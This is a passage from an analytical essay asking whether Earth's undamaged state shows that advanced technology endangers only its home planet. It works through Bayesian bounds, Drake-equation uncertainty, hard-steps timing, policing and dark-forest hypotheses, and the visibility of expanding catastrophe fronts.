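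The example also assumes that N and q are independent. Suppose instead we believed that either N = 0 and q = 0, or N = 1,000 and q = 0.01. Silence would then almost rule out q = 0.01. If we believed that either N = 1,000 and q = 0, or N = 0 and q = 0.01, we would expect silence in both cases and learn nothing from it. Verendel and Häggström found that their conclusions also depended on the prior when they asked what the discovery of primitive life elsewhere would imply about humanity's chances of becoming a civilisation visible across the universe. The discovery was bad news if they treated the difficulty of each stage of development as independent, and good news if they assumed that all the stages were easy or hard together, though they call the second assumption too extreme to be a very good choice.

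### Only the product is constrained

The probability of silence, approximately e^(−Nq), depends only on the product of N and q. Ten neighbours with a 10 per cent chance each, 100 with a 1 per cent chance and 1,000 with a 0.1 per cent chance would all produce one catastrophe on average. The probabilities of silence in these cases are 35, 37 and 37 per cent. The first differs slightly because the exponential approximation is less accurate when q is large. We therefore can't tell from an undamaged Earth which of these cases is ours.

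At the 5 per cent threshold, silence shows that Nq is less than about three. To get a bound on q, we have to divide by N, which we must estimate from other evidence. People who say that the silence proves technology safe at a distance have usually assumed a large N, often without saying so.

Searches for alien signals have the same problem. Tsumura (2026), in *Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks*, derives a limit of three on the expected number of civilisations within detection range, assuming an ideal survey that would have found them all. The bound on q contains the same three. The expected number depends on both how common civilisations are and how far away we can detect them, so the limit isn't a limit on how common they are.

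*Bayesian approach to SETI* (Grimaldi and Marcy, 2018) combines the share of stars with a transmitter, the number of stars and the duration of the signals into one quantity, the average number of signals crossing the Earth. If this average were one and transmissions lasted about 100 years, the galaxy could still contain about a thousand signals, most of which would miss the Earth. A survey that finds nothing can limit the average, but it can't show whether transmitters are rare or their signals are brief.

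The product also explains why some beliefs that seem compatible at first conflict once we consider the silence. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an essay about unfriendly artificial intelligence that expands through space, points out that the silence is evidence against there being both many civilisations like ours and a high chance that each produces such an expansion. The more firmly we believe one of these claims, the more we should doubt the other. In the worked example, someone who still believes that q = 0.01 after considering the silence must be almost certain that N = 0.

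Whether we should lower our estimate of N or of q depends on how much we knew about each beforehand. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found that the absence of visible aliens mostly lowers our estimates of whichever factors are most uncertain. If we knew N to within a factor of ten but had no idea whether q was one in ten or one in a billion, the silence would mostly lower our estimate of q. But we know so little about how often life and intelligence arise that it is hard to claim we know N nearly that well.

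### Why the silence cannot reassure us about ourselves

The likelihood of the silence, (1 − q)^N, does not depend on L, the chance that a local catastrophe destroys a civilisation.

For example, suppose there were 1,000 neighbours, q is 0.001, and L is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent. About 100 of the neighbours destroyed themselves at home in the first case, and about 900 in the second. The probability that the Earth would be undamaged is 37 per cent in both cases, so after observing that it is undamaged, we should still think the two values of L equally likely.

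A reader's comment under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* raises the extreme possibility that physics is "booby trapped", so that every technological civilisation eventually performs an experiment that unexpectedly wrecks its planet. L would then be close to one, but if the damage never left the planet, we would see the same silence until our own physicists performed the experiment.

The silence can change our estimate of L only if we assume a reason why q is low. Widespread caution would be mildly reassuring and early extinction would be alarming, but we can't tell from the silence which explanation is right.

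The Great Filter argument treats the absence of visible aliens as a reason to worry that L is short, but Sandberg and colleagues think it should not worry us much. In their calculations, this absence reduced the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on which observations they included. It reduced the median estimate of L, how long detectable civilisations last, by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that it is very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. This would change if we could estimate the difficulty of the steps behind us to within less than about seven powers of ten.

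The result is a good reply to people who think the empty sky means we are doomed, but weakening the argument for pessimism doesn't show that we are safe.

### When the neighbours' fates are linked

The bound of 0.3 per cent for 1,000 neighbours assumes 1,000 independent trials, but the neighbours all live under the same laws of physics. If those laws make empty space stable rather than metastable, for example, no civilisation can trigger vacuum decay.

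Let *c* be the probability that physics permits a particular catastrophe, and let q now be the chance that a civilisation causes it if physics permits it. The chance of silence from N neighbours is then

(1 − c) + c(1 − q)^N

As N grows, the second term vanishes but the first does not, so the probability of silence is at least 1 − c even with a million neighbours. Sandberg and colleagues use a formula of the same form for the possibility that astronomers systematically fail to recognise alien activity. More observations tend to cancel out separate mistakes but can't remove a mistake that affects all of them.

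The worked example already includes this kind of link, because q was either zero for everybody or 0.01 for everybody. If instead each neighbour independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the average chance would be the same, but the probability of silence from 1,000 neighbours would be only 0.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the linked case. If we again begin with even odds on whether there were any neighbours, silence in the independent case makes us 99 per cent sure that there were none. In the linked case we are only 67 per cent sure, because the silence may also be explained by physics forbidding the catastrophe.

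A shared cause can also make a single neighbour very informative. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, describe a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who imagined dropping an unknown chemical into many beakers of water. We should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none, because it would be a strange coincidence if small differences between the beakers determined the result. The result in one beaker is therefore good evidence of what will happen in the others.

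Angerhausen and colleagues include a prior of this kind, which puts nearly all its weight close to zero and one. Under their updating rule, a single negative result lowers the average estimate from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If we had started by treating every value as equally likely, the same result would lower it only to 33 per cent. So if a catastrophe were practically inevitable wherever it was permitted, one neighbour that passed the relevant stage unharmed would almost rule it out, and the next 999 would add little. Kipping and Lewis warn that Jaynes assumed an outside observer, whose existence did not depend on the result, and that we can't count the emergence of life on our own planet in the same way.

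But a catastrophe could be possible everywhere and still almost never happen. Vacuum decay might require machines like Strumia's, which hardly any civilisation would build. Suppose we start with even odds that physics permits vacuum decay, and that if it does, only one civilisation in a million triggers it. Observing 1,000 quiet neighbours would then barely change those odds. The silence is strong evidence that physics rules out a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would otherwise probably have happened.

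Neighbours can also be linked in groups. Suppose 1,000 civilisations descended from ten ancestors, and each family shared its technology and precautions so closely that all its members had the same outcome. We would then have only ten trials, and the bound on q would be 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Balbi and Grimaldi (2020) found a comparable effect in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures* when they allowed life to travel between planets. Discovering life near us would then be weaker evidence of how common it is in the rest of the galaxy, because the nearby cases might share an origin with ours.

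The strongest link would be a protector, one civilisation that stopped every dangerous machine before it left home, as Joseph_Chu speculated. The silence would then be evidence that the protector was effective, and even 1,000 quiet neighbours would put no useful limit on what technology can do when nobody stops it.

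## What has to be true of the neighbours

A protector is only one way the inference could fail. To treat an undamaged Earth as evidence that damage stays local, we have to assume that other civilisations existed, arose early enough and reached the dangerous technology, that nobody stopped them, and that whatever they released would have struck a planet like ours. Any of these assumptions could be false. If there were no neighbours, the conclusion loses its support but could still be true, but if somebody has been stopping civilisations whose damage would otherwise have spread, the conclusion is false.

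### Whether they existed

Most estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy at any one time start from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in the 1960s. It multiplies together the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fractions of such planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years for which a civilisation stays detectable. Published results range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

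People usually estimate the number of civilisations using a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this creates most of the puzzle, because it treats guesses as measurements. Suppose there are nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying them gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation at each star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, and repeats this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of the trials. The average is still 100 civilisations, but most of that average comes from a minority of very crowded galaxies.

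They then gave each factor in the real equation a range reflecting current scientific knowledge. The range for the origin of life is by far the widest. How often life begins depends on how long the right conditions last, how much suitable water or rock there is and how fast the chemistry goes. The speed of the chemistry alone is uncertain by more than 100 powers of ten. With these ranges, the average number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. The probability that we are alone is 52 per cent for the Milky Way and 38 per cent for the observable universe. When they instead drew the factors from other people's published guesses, which probably lean towards optimism, those probabilities were 30 and 10 per cent.

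The result comes from the width of the range for the origin of life, and a critic could object to that. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is 41 per cent. But anyone who wants to avoid the result has to claim to know roughly how often life begins, and nobody knows that.

These figures do not account for the silence. When Sandberg and colleagues include it, the probability that we are alone in the galaxy rises to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on which evidence they use. The failure to hear radio signals barely changes the probability. Spahn and Teufl (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* that we have been listening for only about 65 years. Over a wide range of assumptions in their model, the median chance that we would have received a signal by now is below 42 per cent, and below 6 per cent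 if other planets take as long as the Earth did to produce technology. The 99.6 per cent figure comes from the absence of any interstellar settlement. That is much the same evidence as the absence of spreading catastrophes, so anyone who starts from 99.6 per cent and then adds the absence of catastrophes is counting much of the evidence twice.

Extinct civilisations also matter here, because their machines could outlast them, but the Drake equation gives only the number alive now. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, works through the most optimistic case, in which one civilisation arises in the galaxy every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, only about 1,000 would exist at present, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light years away. But some ten billion would have existed over the history of the galaxy, and any of them could have launched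 such machines.

Including extinct civilisations as well as living ones only slightly lowers the chance that there were never any neighbours. In a rough calculation using the ranges that Sandberg and colleagues chose, the chance falls from 52 per cent to about 44. If life begins on only one planet in 10³⁰, neighbours are unlikely to appear even in ten billion years. The earlier worked example was therefore about right to assume even odds of having no neighbours.

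#### The evidence from timing

The history of life on Earth gives some reason to think that civilisations are rarer still. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life appeared here late in the time available to it. It took more than four billion years, and in roughly another billion the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life. Nothing obvious connects the time evolution needs to produce intelligent life with the time a planet stays habitable, so we would expect one to be much longer than the other. If evolution usually needed much less time, we should have appeared early. If it usually needed much more, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would probably produce them late, as ours did. Carter concluded that our evolution included one or more *hard steps*, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays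 habitable.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned this into a calculation about four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They assumed that each transition had a constant chance of happening per unit of time. Their prior for the average wait gave equal probability to every power of ten, from a bacterium's doubling time up to ten billion billion years. They then corrected for the fact that nobody would be here to study the transitions unless all four had happened in time.

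Without the correction, the fossil dates would suggest that all four transitions are fairly quick. With it, very short waits are still improbable, but the likelihood never falls to zero, however long the average wait becomes. In one four-step version, there is a nearly 99 per cent probability that an Earth-like planet's chance of producing intelligence in time is less than one in a trillion. Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, estimate that the Milky Way has about a billion such planets, so if the chance is that low, we are almost certainly alone in it.

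Some of this comes from the prior, which already gave a 61 per cent probability to chances below one in a trillion. We can't use the fossils to tell a long wait from a much longer one. But the prior would have to be very narrow to change the result. In a three-step version, we would have to rule out average waits longer than about 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence has a better than one-in-ten chance of arising.

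In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. A step is thought to be hard mainly because it seems to have happened only once. They reply that it may have happened at other times and left no trace. A small group of amoebae acquired photosynthetic organs about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants, and biologists know of only three species. If the group had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice. The first success may also prevent a second, by filling the available space or changing the planet. When bacteria filled the air with oxygen, for example, they destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

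Mills and colleagues explain the timing by geology. Humans and some of their necessary ancestors could not have lived on the early Earth, so they could evolve only once the environment had changed. That would remove Carter's coincidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a simpler version, in which two late transitions were impossible until there was enough oxygen. Quick transitions became more probable, but chances below one in a trillion still had more than 60 per cent of the probability. Late oxygen is therefore not enough by itself, and the geological explanation needs a separate environmental reason for each long delay. Mills and colleagues describe their explanation as a testable alternative and not a refutation.

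The correction for our own existence is also disputed. Carter held that finding life on Earth is no evidence that life begins easily, because we would find it here either way. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, a 2026 paper, summarises Whitmire's reply from 2023 and 2025. Whitmire argued that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it appeared, and that its appearance then does favour the view that life begins easily. More fossils would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to reason from our own existence. A second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence, because it would directly rule out the extremely long waits for life to begin.

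Nobody can therefore say that the chance we have had no neighbours is close to zero, which people who find the silence reassuring need to assume. If we have had none, the silence is weaker evidence that a planet's technology endangers only itself, but it is not evidence that the technology endangers others.

### Whether they are old enough

Age is a much smaller problem, at least within the Milky Way. Behroozi and Peeples calculate that the Solar System formed after about 80 per cent of the galaxy's existing Earth-like planets. An earlier calculation, *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, had put the figure at 74 per cent. In *Terrestrial planets across space and time*, Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2016) find that rocky planets around stars like the Sun are on average about seven billion years old, and those around small red stars eight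 billion, compared with 4.5 billion for the Earth.

Observations support the models, though the ages of stars are hard to measure. *Probing the Limits of Habitability* (2025) lists rocky planets at distances from their stars where water could be liquid. Of the 46 host stars with an estimated age, 22 are nominally older than the Earth. *KOI-3158* (2015) describes a system of Earth-sized planets that is 11.2 billion years old, the oldest known at the time. When the Earth formed, those planets were already older than the Earth is today.

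These head starts are far longer than the journey. The self-copying probes that stop for 500 years at each star would need about six million years to cross the galaxy, and a typical rocky planet has had 2.5 billion more years than Earth. If civilisations always took 4.5 billion years to develop, roughly 800 million Earth-like planets in the Milky Way would have had time to produce a neighbour. But Earth is our only example of how long this takes. If nine billion years were normal and Earth were unusually quick, only the oldest planets would have had time.

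Including other galaxies adds less than their number suggests, because we see distant galaxies as they were long ago. Zackrisson and colleagues find that the rocky planets on our past light cone have an average age of only 1.7 billion years. Most were therefore too young to have produced a civilisation at the Earth's pace by the latest time from which anything could have reached us. But there are so many galaxies that this may not matter. Kipping also ran his calculation with no outbreaks until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which gives the oldest well-dated rocky planets as long as the Earth needed to produce a civilisation. Even then, one outbreak per 240,000 galaxies, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, would fill half the universe by today.

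If all the other civilisations arose too late for us to see any destruction they caused, the inference is again weakened. This is less reassuring than if there were no other civilisations, because fronts could be on their way. Far more civilisations may also arise in the future than have arisen so far. Behroozi and Peeples estimate that, if the gas around galaxies keeps forming stars, the Earth formed before at least 92 per cent of all the planets like it that will ever exist.

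### Whether they reached the dangerous technology

The chance q covers all technological civilisations, including those that die out or lose interest in space before they build anything that can leave their planetary system. So q can be small even if the technology is extremely dangerous to every civilisation that reaches it.

Suppose that only ten of 1,000 neighbours reached the dangerous stage. With only ten trials of the technology, the upper bound on the chance that a civilisation at this stage causes a spreading catastrophe would again be 26 per cent, and this is the relevant figure for a civilisation about to reach it.

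It is harder to believe that all of them stopped short. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, a galaxy that had produced a million would still have 10,000 left, so this would do little to explain why we see nobody. The astronomer Jason Wright and his colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that need every civilisation to behave the same way. A planet that lost one civilisation might also produce another. Crawford suggests that a world like the Earth could produce technological species dozens of times over a billion years.

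A shared obstacle is more plausible if it comes from the technology than from politics or taste. For instance, if self-copying factories are much harder to build than they look, every civilisation will stop at the same point without needing to agree.

The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Nuclear weapons came early in our history, but machines able to damage other stars may come thousands of years later, if at all. Only civilisations that survived everything before then will reach them, and these may be unusually careful. If so, their record would be weak evidence of what a reckless civilisation could do with the same machines.

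If most neighbours never developed technology that could do damage at a distance, the absence of visible destruction is proportionally weaker evidence that such damage is impossible. If they never developed it because they died first, that absence is evidence that people are in danger rather than safe.

### Whether somebody keeps order

The failures so far leave us with too few trials. Policing is different, because any number of dangerous civilisations could have arisen and we would still see no destruction.

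The best-known idea of this kind is John Ball's zoo hypothesis (1973), which holds that aliens know about us and deliberately stay hidden. By itself, this explains only why nobody has contacted us. A galaxy of hidden aliens could still contain one careless civilisation whose machines consumed the Earth, so the others would have to restrain it as well as themselves. Brin's *The Great Silence* (1983) ends with a gentler possibility, in a passage reprinted in Science Frontiers. An old civilisation might have taught later ones to respect the potential of young life, and the silence would then be like that of a nursery, where the adults speak softly. In that case, we are safe as long as every civilisation keeps to the custom.

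Crawford thinks that if civilisations have been common, deliberate hiding is the most plausible explanation for why we see no sign of them. He and Dirk Schulze-Makuch summed up the choice in 2024 as "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that civilisations have been very rare. But Crawford sees no reason why many independent civilisations should all obey the same rules, so he leans towards the view that civilisations have been very rare.

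Two studies of how such an agreement could form support this doubt. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) argues that each dominant civilisation would have to pass the rule on to the next without a break, which requires at least one early civilisation to last an extremely long time. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) finds that a single community covers the galaxy only if civilisations last much longer than a million years and all arise fairly close together in time. Otherwise they form separate groups, even if one civilisation is very old, and a group that never agreed to leave the Earth alone can ignore the others' rules.

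These results concern agreement and shared culture, so they count less against a single power that arrived first and rules by force. The philosopher Magnus Vinding describes "quiet expansionists", civilisations that spread across vast distances without visibly changing the space they occupy. They let life evolve there but prevent any new civilisation from becoming powerful enough to rival them. If the first expansionist civilisation in a region were of this kind, it could impose the same rule on every civilisation that came later, perhaps over a billion light years.

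Vinding suggests that a civilisation might expand and then hide because it finds it easier to stay united when thinly spread, wants to study young civilisations, or fears enemies it has not yet met. A rebel group could stop hiding, but a much larger force would pursue it. The main objection is that a civilisation that leaves most starlight unused has less energy to spend on expansion, so a more visible rival might overtake it. Vinding answers that leaving the stars alone could also free resources for expansion, and that quiet and visible civilisations might reach the same maximum speed. He argues only that we shouldn't treat the small probability of quiet expansionists as zero. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a related case for machine industries that spread without an obvious signature, and concludes that not seeing a frontier is only weak evidence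 that nobody is expanding.

Police would have a much better chance of stopping a dangerous machine if they were already in the system where it was being built, as quiet expansionists would be. A force that reacts only after an outbreak would probably be too late, and it could not react to vacuum decay at all. Sagan and Newman suggested that some civilisations might build probes to prey on self-copying probes, but Kipping cites work by Duncan Forgan, who found that such hunters generally don't reduce the self-copying population by much.

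Deterrence could keep the peace without any police if fear of retaliation stopped everyone from launching destructive machines. For that threat to work, somebody must be able to do serious damage in another star system, so technology would still be dangerous across interstellar distances. Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, so the more likely a catastrophe is to start by mistake, the less deterrence can explain why we see no destruction.

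If any of these arrangements exists, the silence suggests that technology is dangerous enough to need policing, rather than that it is harmless. The policing would not necessarily protect us. Mills and colleagues mention the possibility of a "galactic immune system", in which an older species stops or exterminates anybody who tries to leave home. That species would then be the greatest danger to a civilisation just learning to travel.

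Policing of any kind is improbable because it must work for billions of years, everywhere that matters, without leaving any sign we have noticed. But for someone who is sure that civilisations are common and that self-copying probes are feasible, the alternatives are not obviously more probable.

### Whether a destroyer would already have struck us

A front that consumes every planet it reaches has had 4.5 billion years to consume Earth. Our survival is therefore evidence against such a front, although only survivors can report it. It is weaker evidence against a destroyer that chooses its targets, which could have spared Earth.

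Brin's essay *Xenology* calls machines of this kind "deadly probes" and compares them with the Berserkers, life-exterminating robots in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction. A single civilisation could make life rare across the galaxy by releasing them accidentally. As with the hostile machines Stross described, what our survival shows about them depends on whether they attack anything alive or wait for signs of technology before attacking.

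In *Beware general visible prey*, the post that quoted Stross, Hanson (2015) compared such attacks with how people have preyed on one another. Human groups all live off much the same resources, so an attacker who can rob one can usually rob the next, and whole groups can disappear. For most of history, distance and concealment limited the damage. Foragers lived far apart, moved unpredictably and owned little worth taking, and farmers could flee to mountains, jungles or the sea. A civilisation that fills its planetary system with machinery, as ours has barely begun to do, has much worth taking and nowhere to hide it.

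Under the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, even civilisations with nothing worth stealing are in danger. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) sets out its two premises: nobody can be sure of a distant civilisation's intentions, and a backward civilisation may suddenly advance and become a threat. On these premises, it is safest to stay hidden and destroy anybody you find.

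Naudé presents this as a game between the Earth and an alien civilisation that has detected it. The aliens can strike or do nothing. If they strike, they gain a little, because the Earth can never attack them. If they do nothing, the Earth may later find them and face the same choice, and its best move would then be to strike. Reasoning backwards from that move, the aliens strike at once.

The conclusion depends on the payoffs, though. In this game, an attacker loses nothing by striking, nobody else is watching, and peaceful contact is worth no more than never meeting. The aliens would do better to leave us alone if the losses from striking outweighed the small gain in safety, or if contact brought some benefit and the Earth preferred it to attacking. Naudé mentions that an attacker might hesitate in case the strike gave away its own position, but the game leaves this out. The game shows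 that mutual fear could lead to destruction under certain conditions, but not that those conditions hold in the galaxy.

Our survival so far is weak evidence against such hunters, because only nearby ones would have had time to destroy us. A hunter *d* light years away hears our first signals after *d* years, and a weapon moving at a fraction *v* of the speed of light takes another *d/v* years to arrive. If the Earth has been audible for a century, the hunter could have destroyed us by now only if *d*(1 + 1/*v*) is less than 100. For a weapon that travels at the speed of light, the hunter would have to be within 50 light years, a region that contains about 2,100 of the galaxy's 100 billion stars at the density that Spahn and Teufl use. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would have to be within about nine light years, a region that contains about 13 stars.

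Even then, the hunters would have to be able to detect us. Spahn and Teufl think that the Earth's stray radio signals would be detectable from a few light years away at most, although Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate of nearly 60. Some attacks would have had even less time to work. Naudé mentions that malicious computer code could be sent by radio, but this could harm only a civilisation with radio telescopes to receive it, and ours has had large arrays only since the 1960s.

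Our survival is a better test if the hunters have already spread. If there were a dormant machine in every planetary system, including this one, distance would not delay it, and it would have failed to act on a century of our broadcasts. Our survival is therefore fairly good evidence against machines that are so common and so quick to act, but no evidence against machines that wait for something more threatening, such as a colony on another planet. Stross pointed out that a filter ahead of us need only work against colonisation, not against life itself.

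The dark forest hypothesis also has an internal difficulty. If hunters fear that a backward civilisation will suddenly advance, waiting for its radio signals is risky, because the civilisation may have become dangerous by the time the weapon arrives. They would do better to strike living planets before any technology appears. Crawford notes that the Earth has had an observable biosphere for billions of years, with no evidence that anyone came to investigate. So the more cautious we suppose the hunters are, the harder it is to explain why we are here. A defender can reply that living planets may be too numerous to attack without attracting attention, while technology is rare enough to deal with case by case.

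That reply may be right, and if it is, the inference is reversed. In that case, damage can cross interstellar space, the civilisations we might have heard from are hiding or dead, and the Earth is intact because it only recently became a target.

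## What we could have seen

Alien technology that sought out and killed planets one at a time would leave little for a telescope to find. An expanding front that consumed everything it reached should be much easier to see, though we would see a fast one only shortly before it arrived.

### How much warning a front gives

Let c be the speed of light. Light from a catastrophe at distance d reaches us after a time d/c, and the front reaches us after d/v. The warning time is the difference:

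d(1/v − 1/c)

The speed also determines how large a region the catastrophe is visible from at any one time. Its light fills a growing sphere, and the front fills a smaller sphere inside it, with v/c times the radius. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the front has overrun (v/c)³ of the lit volume. Only observers in the remaining 1 − (v/c)³ can see the catastrophe, because the front kills everyone it reaches.

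| Speed of the front | Warning from 100,000 light years away | Share of the lit volume not yet overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the speed of light | 900,000 years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 100,000 years | 87.5% |
| 90% | 11,000 years | 27% |
| 99.9% | 100 years | 0.3% |

Very slow fronts would be hard to miss. Suppose a physics experiment accidentally made the vacuum collapse at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. (This is only an illustration, since real vacuum decay would travel almost at the speed of light.) After five million years, the collapsed region would have a radius of 500 light years. At the density of stars near the Sun, it would have destroyed about two million of them. If the experiment took place 10,000 light years away, people on Earth could watch the region grow for nearly 100 million years. If civilisations in our galaxy often ended this way, astronomers would have noticed.

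At higher speeds, telescopes are much less help inside the Milky Way, because the warning time is short compared with the galaxy's history. Suppose a front set out from 100,000 light years away at a tenth of the speed of light, at some random time in the last five billion years. It would be visible for 900,000 years before it arrived. The chance that we would be living in that period is less than one in 5,000, and the front would almost certainly have reached us long ago.

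We would have much longer warning of a front from another galaxy. At the same speed, a front from a billion light years away would arrive nine billion years after its light, even ignoring the expansion of space. Most of what we can learn from an empty sky is therefore about other galaxies, and it is relevant to our question only if fronts can cross the space between galaxies or fill the galaxy where they start.

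### The chance of an empty sky

Nobody knows where or when catastrophes would start, so suppose they start at random, at a constant rate r per unit volume and time. To keep the mathematics simple, suppose also that space does not expand and that catastrophes have been possible for a time T.

We can see a catastrophe that started a time s ago if it lies within a distance cs, a region of volume (4π/3)c³s³. Integrating this volume over s from zero to T gives (π/3)c³T⁴, and multiplying by r gives the average number of catastrophes whose light has reached us, (π/3)rc³T⁴. A front travels only a distance vs in the same time, so an average of (π/3)rv³T⁴ fronts would have reached us. Kipping derives the same expression for fronts when he calculates how quickly they would fill a non-expanding universe.

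If we know that no front has reached us, the average number of catastrophes in view is the difference between these two figures. Catastrophes that start independently and at random follow the same exponential rule as before, so the chance of seeing none is

exp[−(π/3) r (c³ − v³) T⁴]

where exp[x] means e raised to the power x. As v approaches c, the term c³ − v³ approaches zero and the chance of an empty sky approaches one, however high the rate. This is because any catastrophe close enough for us to see would already have reached us.

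For example, suppose that r is high enough for light from ten catastrophes to have reached us on average.

| Speed of the front | Average number in view if no front has reached us | Chance of an empty sky if no front has reached us | Chance that no front has reached us |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the speed of light | 10 | 0.005% | 99% |
| 50% | 8.8 | 0.02% | 29% |
| 90% | 2.7 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% | 0.006% |
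| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% | 0.005% |

The averages are somewhat too high because they include catastrophes that would have started in regions an earlier front had already overrun. This doesn't affect the chance of an empty sky, since the earliest catastrophe in view would still have happened.

Multiplying the last two columns gives the chance that we are unharmed and see an empty sky, which is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, at every speed. Faster fronts only make our survival more surprising and the empty sky less so.

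With slow fronts, we can also learn from civilisations too far away to count as neighbours. If fronts travel at a tenth of the speed of light, then for every neighbour there would be another 999 civilisations whose catastrophes we could see but whose catastrophes could not yet have harmed us. Even if we have had only one or two neighbours, we can therefore still use what we see in the sky to put a limit on q, if the catastrophes are slow and conspicuous. But a thousandfold increase doesn't help much if life is so rare that we are alone in the observable universe.

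The same calculation works in an expanding universe. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) considers civilisations that spread from galaxy to galaxy and appear at a rate that changes as planets form and life evolves. A more complicated quantity replaces T⁴, but the factor 1 − (v/c)³ stays the same. In this model, if a cube a billion light years across produced one such civilisation about every 127 billion years at the peak rate, light from ten of them would have reached us on average. Even very rare events would therefore produce several visible fronts, if the fronts were slow.

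Olson and Ord also allow for imperfect searches. If astronomers would recognise only some fraction of the fronts in view, the expected number of detections falls in proportion. In the example with ten catastrophes, an average of 8.8 fronts are in view if they move at half the speed of light. If we would recognise only a tenth of them, the chance that the sky would look empty rises from 0.02 per cent to 42 per cent. Olson and Ord do not estimate the fraction for existing data, and it depends on what a front does to the stars it passes.

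### What our own date might reveal

The empty sky limits the rate and the speed only in combination, much as our survival limits only the product of N and q. Either a very low rate or a speed close to that of light would be enough to explain why we see nothing. To learn about the speed, we need a separate estimate of the rate, which two groups of researchers have tried to get from when humanity appeared.

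#### Olson's models

The physicist S. Jay Olson published the first calculation of how expanding civilisations would fill an expanding universe, in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), he asked how many of these civilisations we should expect to see.

As these civilisations fill the universe, they leave less room for newcomers like us, so the rate at which they appear affects when a typical newcomer arrives. Olson assumed that our own date, 13.75 billion years after the Big Bang, was typical, and searched for the rate of appearance that would make it typical. The faster the civilisations expand, the lower this rate has to be.

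In Olson's simplest version, where we arrived at exactly the average date, we should expect to see 35 expanding civilisations if they travel at a tenth of the speed of light. The number falls to 1.2 at three-tenths, 0.24 at half and 0.013 at nine-tenths. The chance of seeing none is therefore practically zero at the lowest speed, but 30 per cent, 79 per cent and 99 per cent at the three higher speeds. The chance rises this quickly with speed because faster civilisations leave fewer places from which we could see them coming, and because they must also be rarer for our date to be typical.

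The result depends heavily on how late we arrived. If we arrived two standard deviations later than the average newcomer, we should expect to see about 1,700 of these civilisations if they expand at a tenth of the speed of light, or 12 if they expand at half the speed of light. Olson thinks existing observations probably rule out the slow-expansion versions of this case. He tried 81 combinations of speed, lateness and assumptions about how often events such as gamma-ray bursts set back the evolution of life. Even unrealistically severe setbacks made only a modest difference.

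In nearly all the combinations, we would have to look at least 250 million light years away, and often much further, to expect to see one expanding civilisation. It would probably look like a growing cluster of altered galaxies rather than a single odd one. These results depend on every civilisation expanding at the same speed. Olson warns that a mixture of rare fast civilisations and common slow ones might change the results substantially.

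#### The grabby model

The economist Robin Hanson, who introduced the Great Filter, later simplified Olson's approach with three colleagues. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), they describe *grabby civilisations*, which expand fast, visibly change the space they hold and stop others arising there. Such a civilisation is a catastrophe for anyone in its way, whatever its intentions. Hanson and his colleagues note that it might even trigger vacuum decay soon after it appears, and its volume would then expand at the speed of light.

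The model has three parameters. The first is a power, n, which sets how steeply the chance of producing a grabby civilisation rises with time. If evolution has to pass through several hard steps, the chance that a region has produced one by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues take n = 6 as their middle estimate, based on the history of life on Earth, and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. The second parameter is how common grabby civilisations are, which they estimate, as Olson did, by treating our date as typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin. The third is how fast these civilisations expand.

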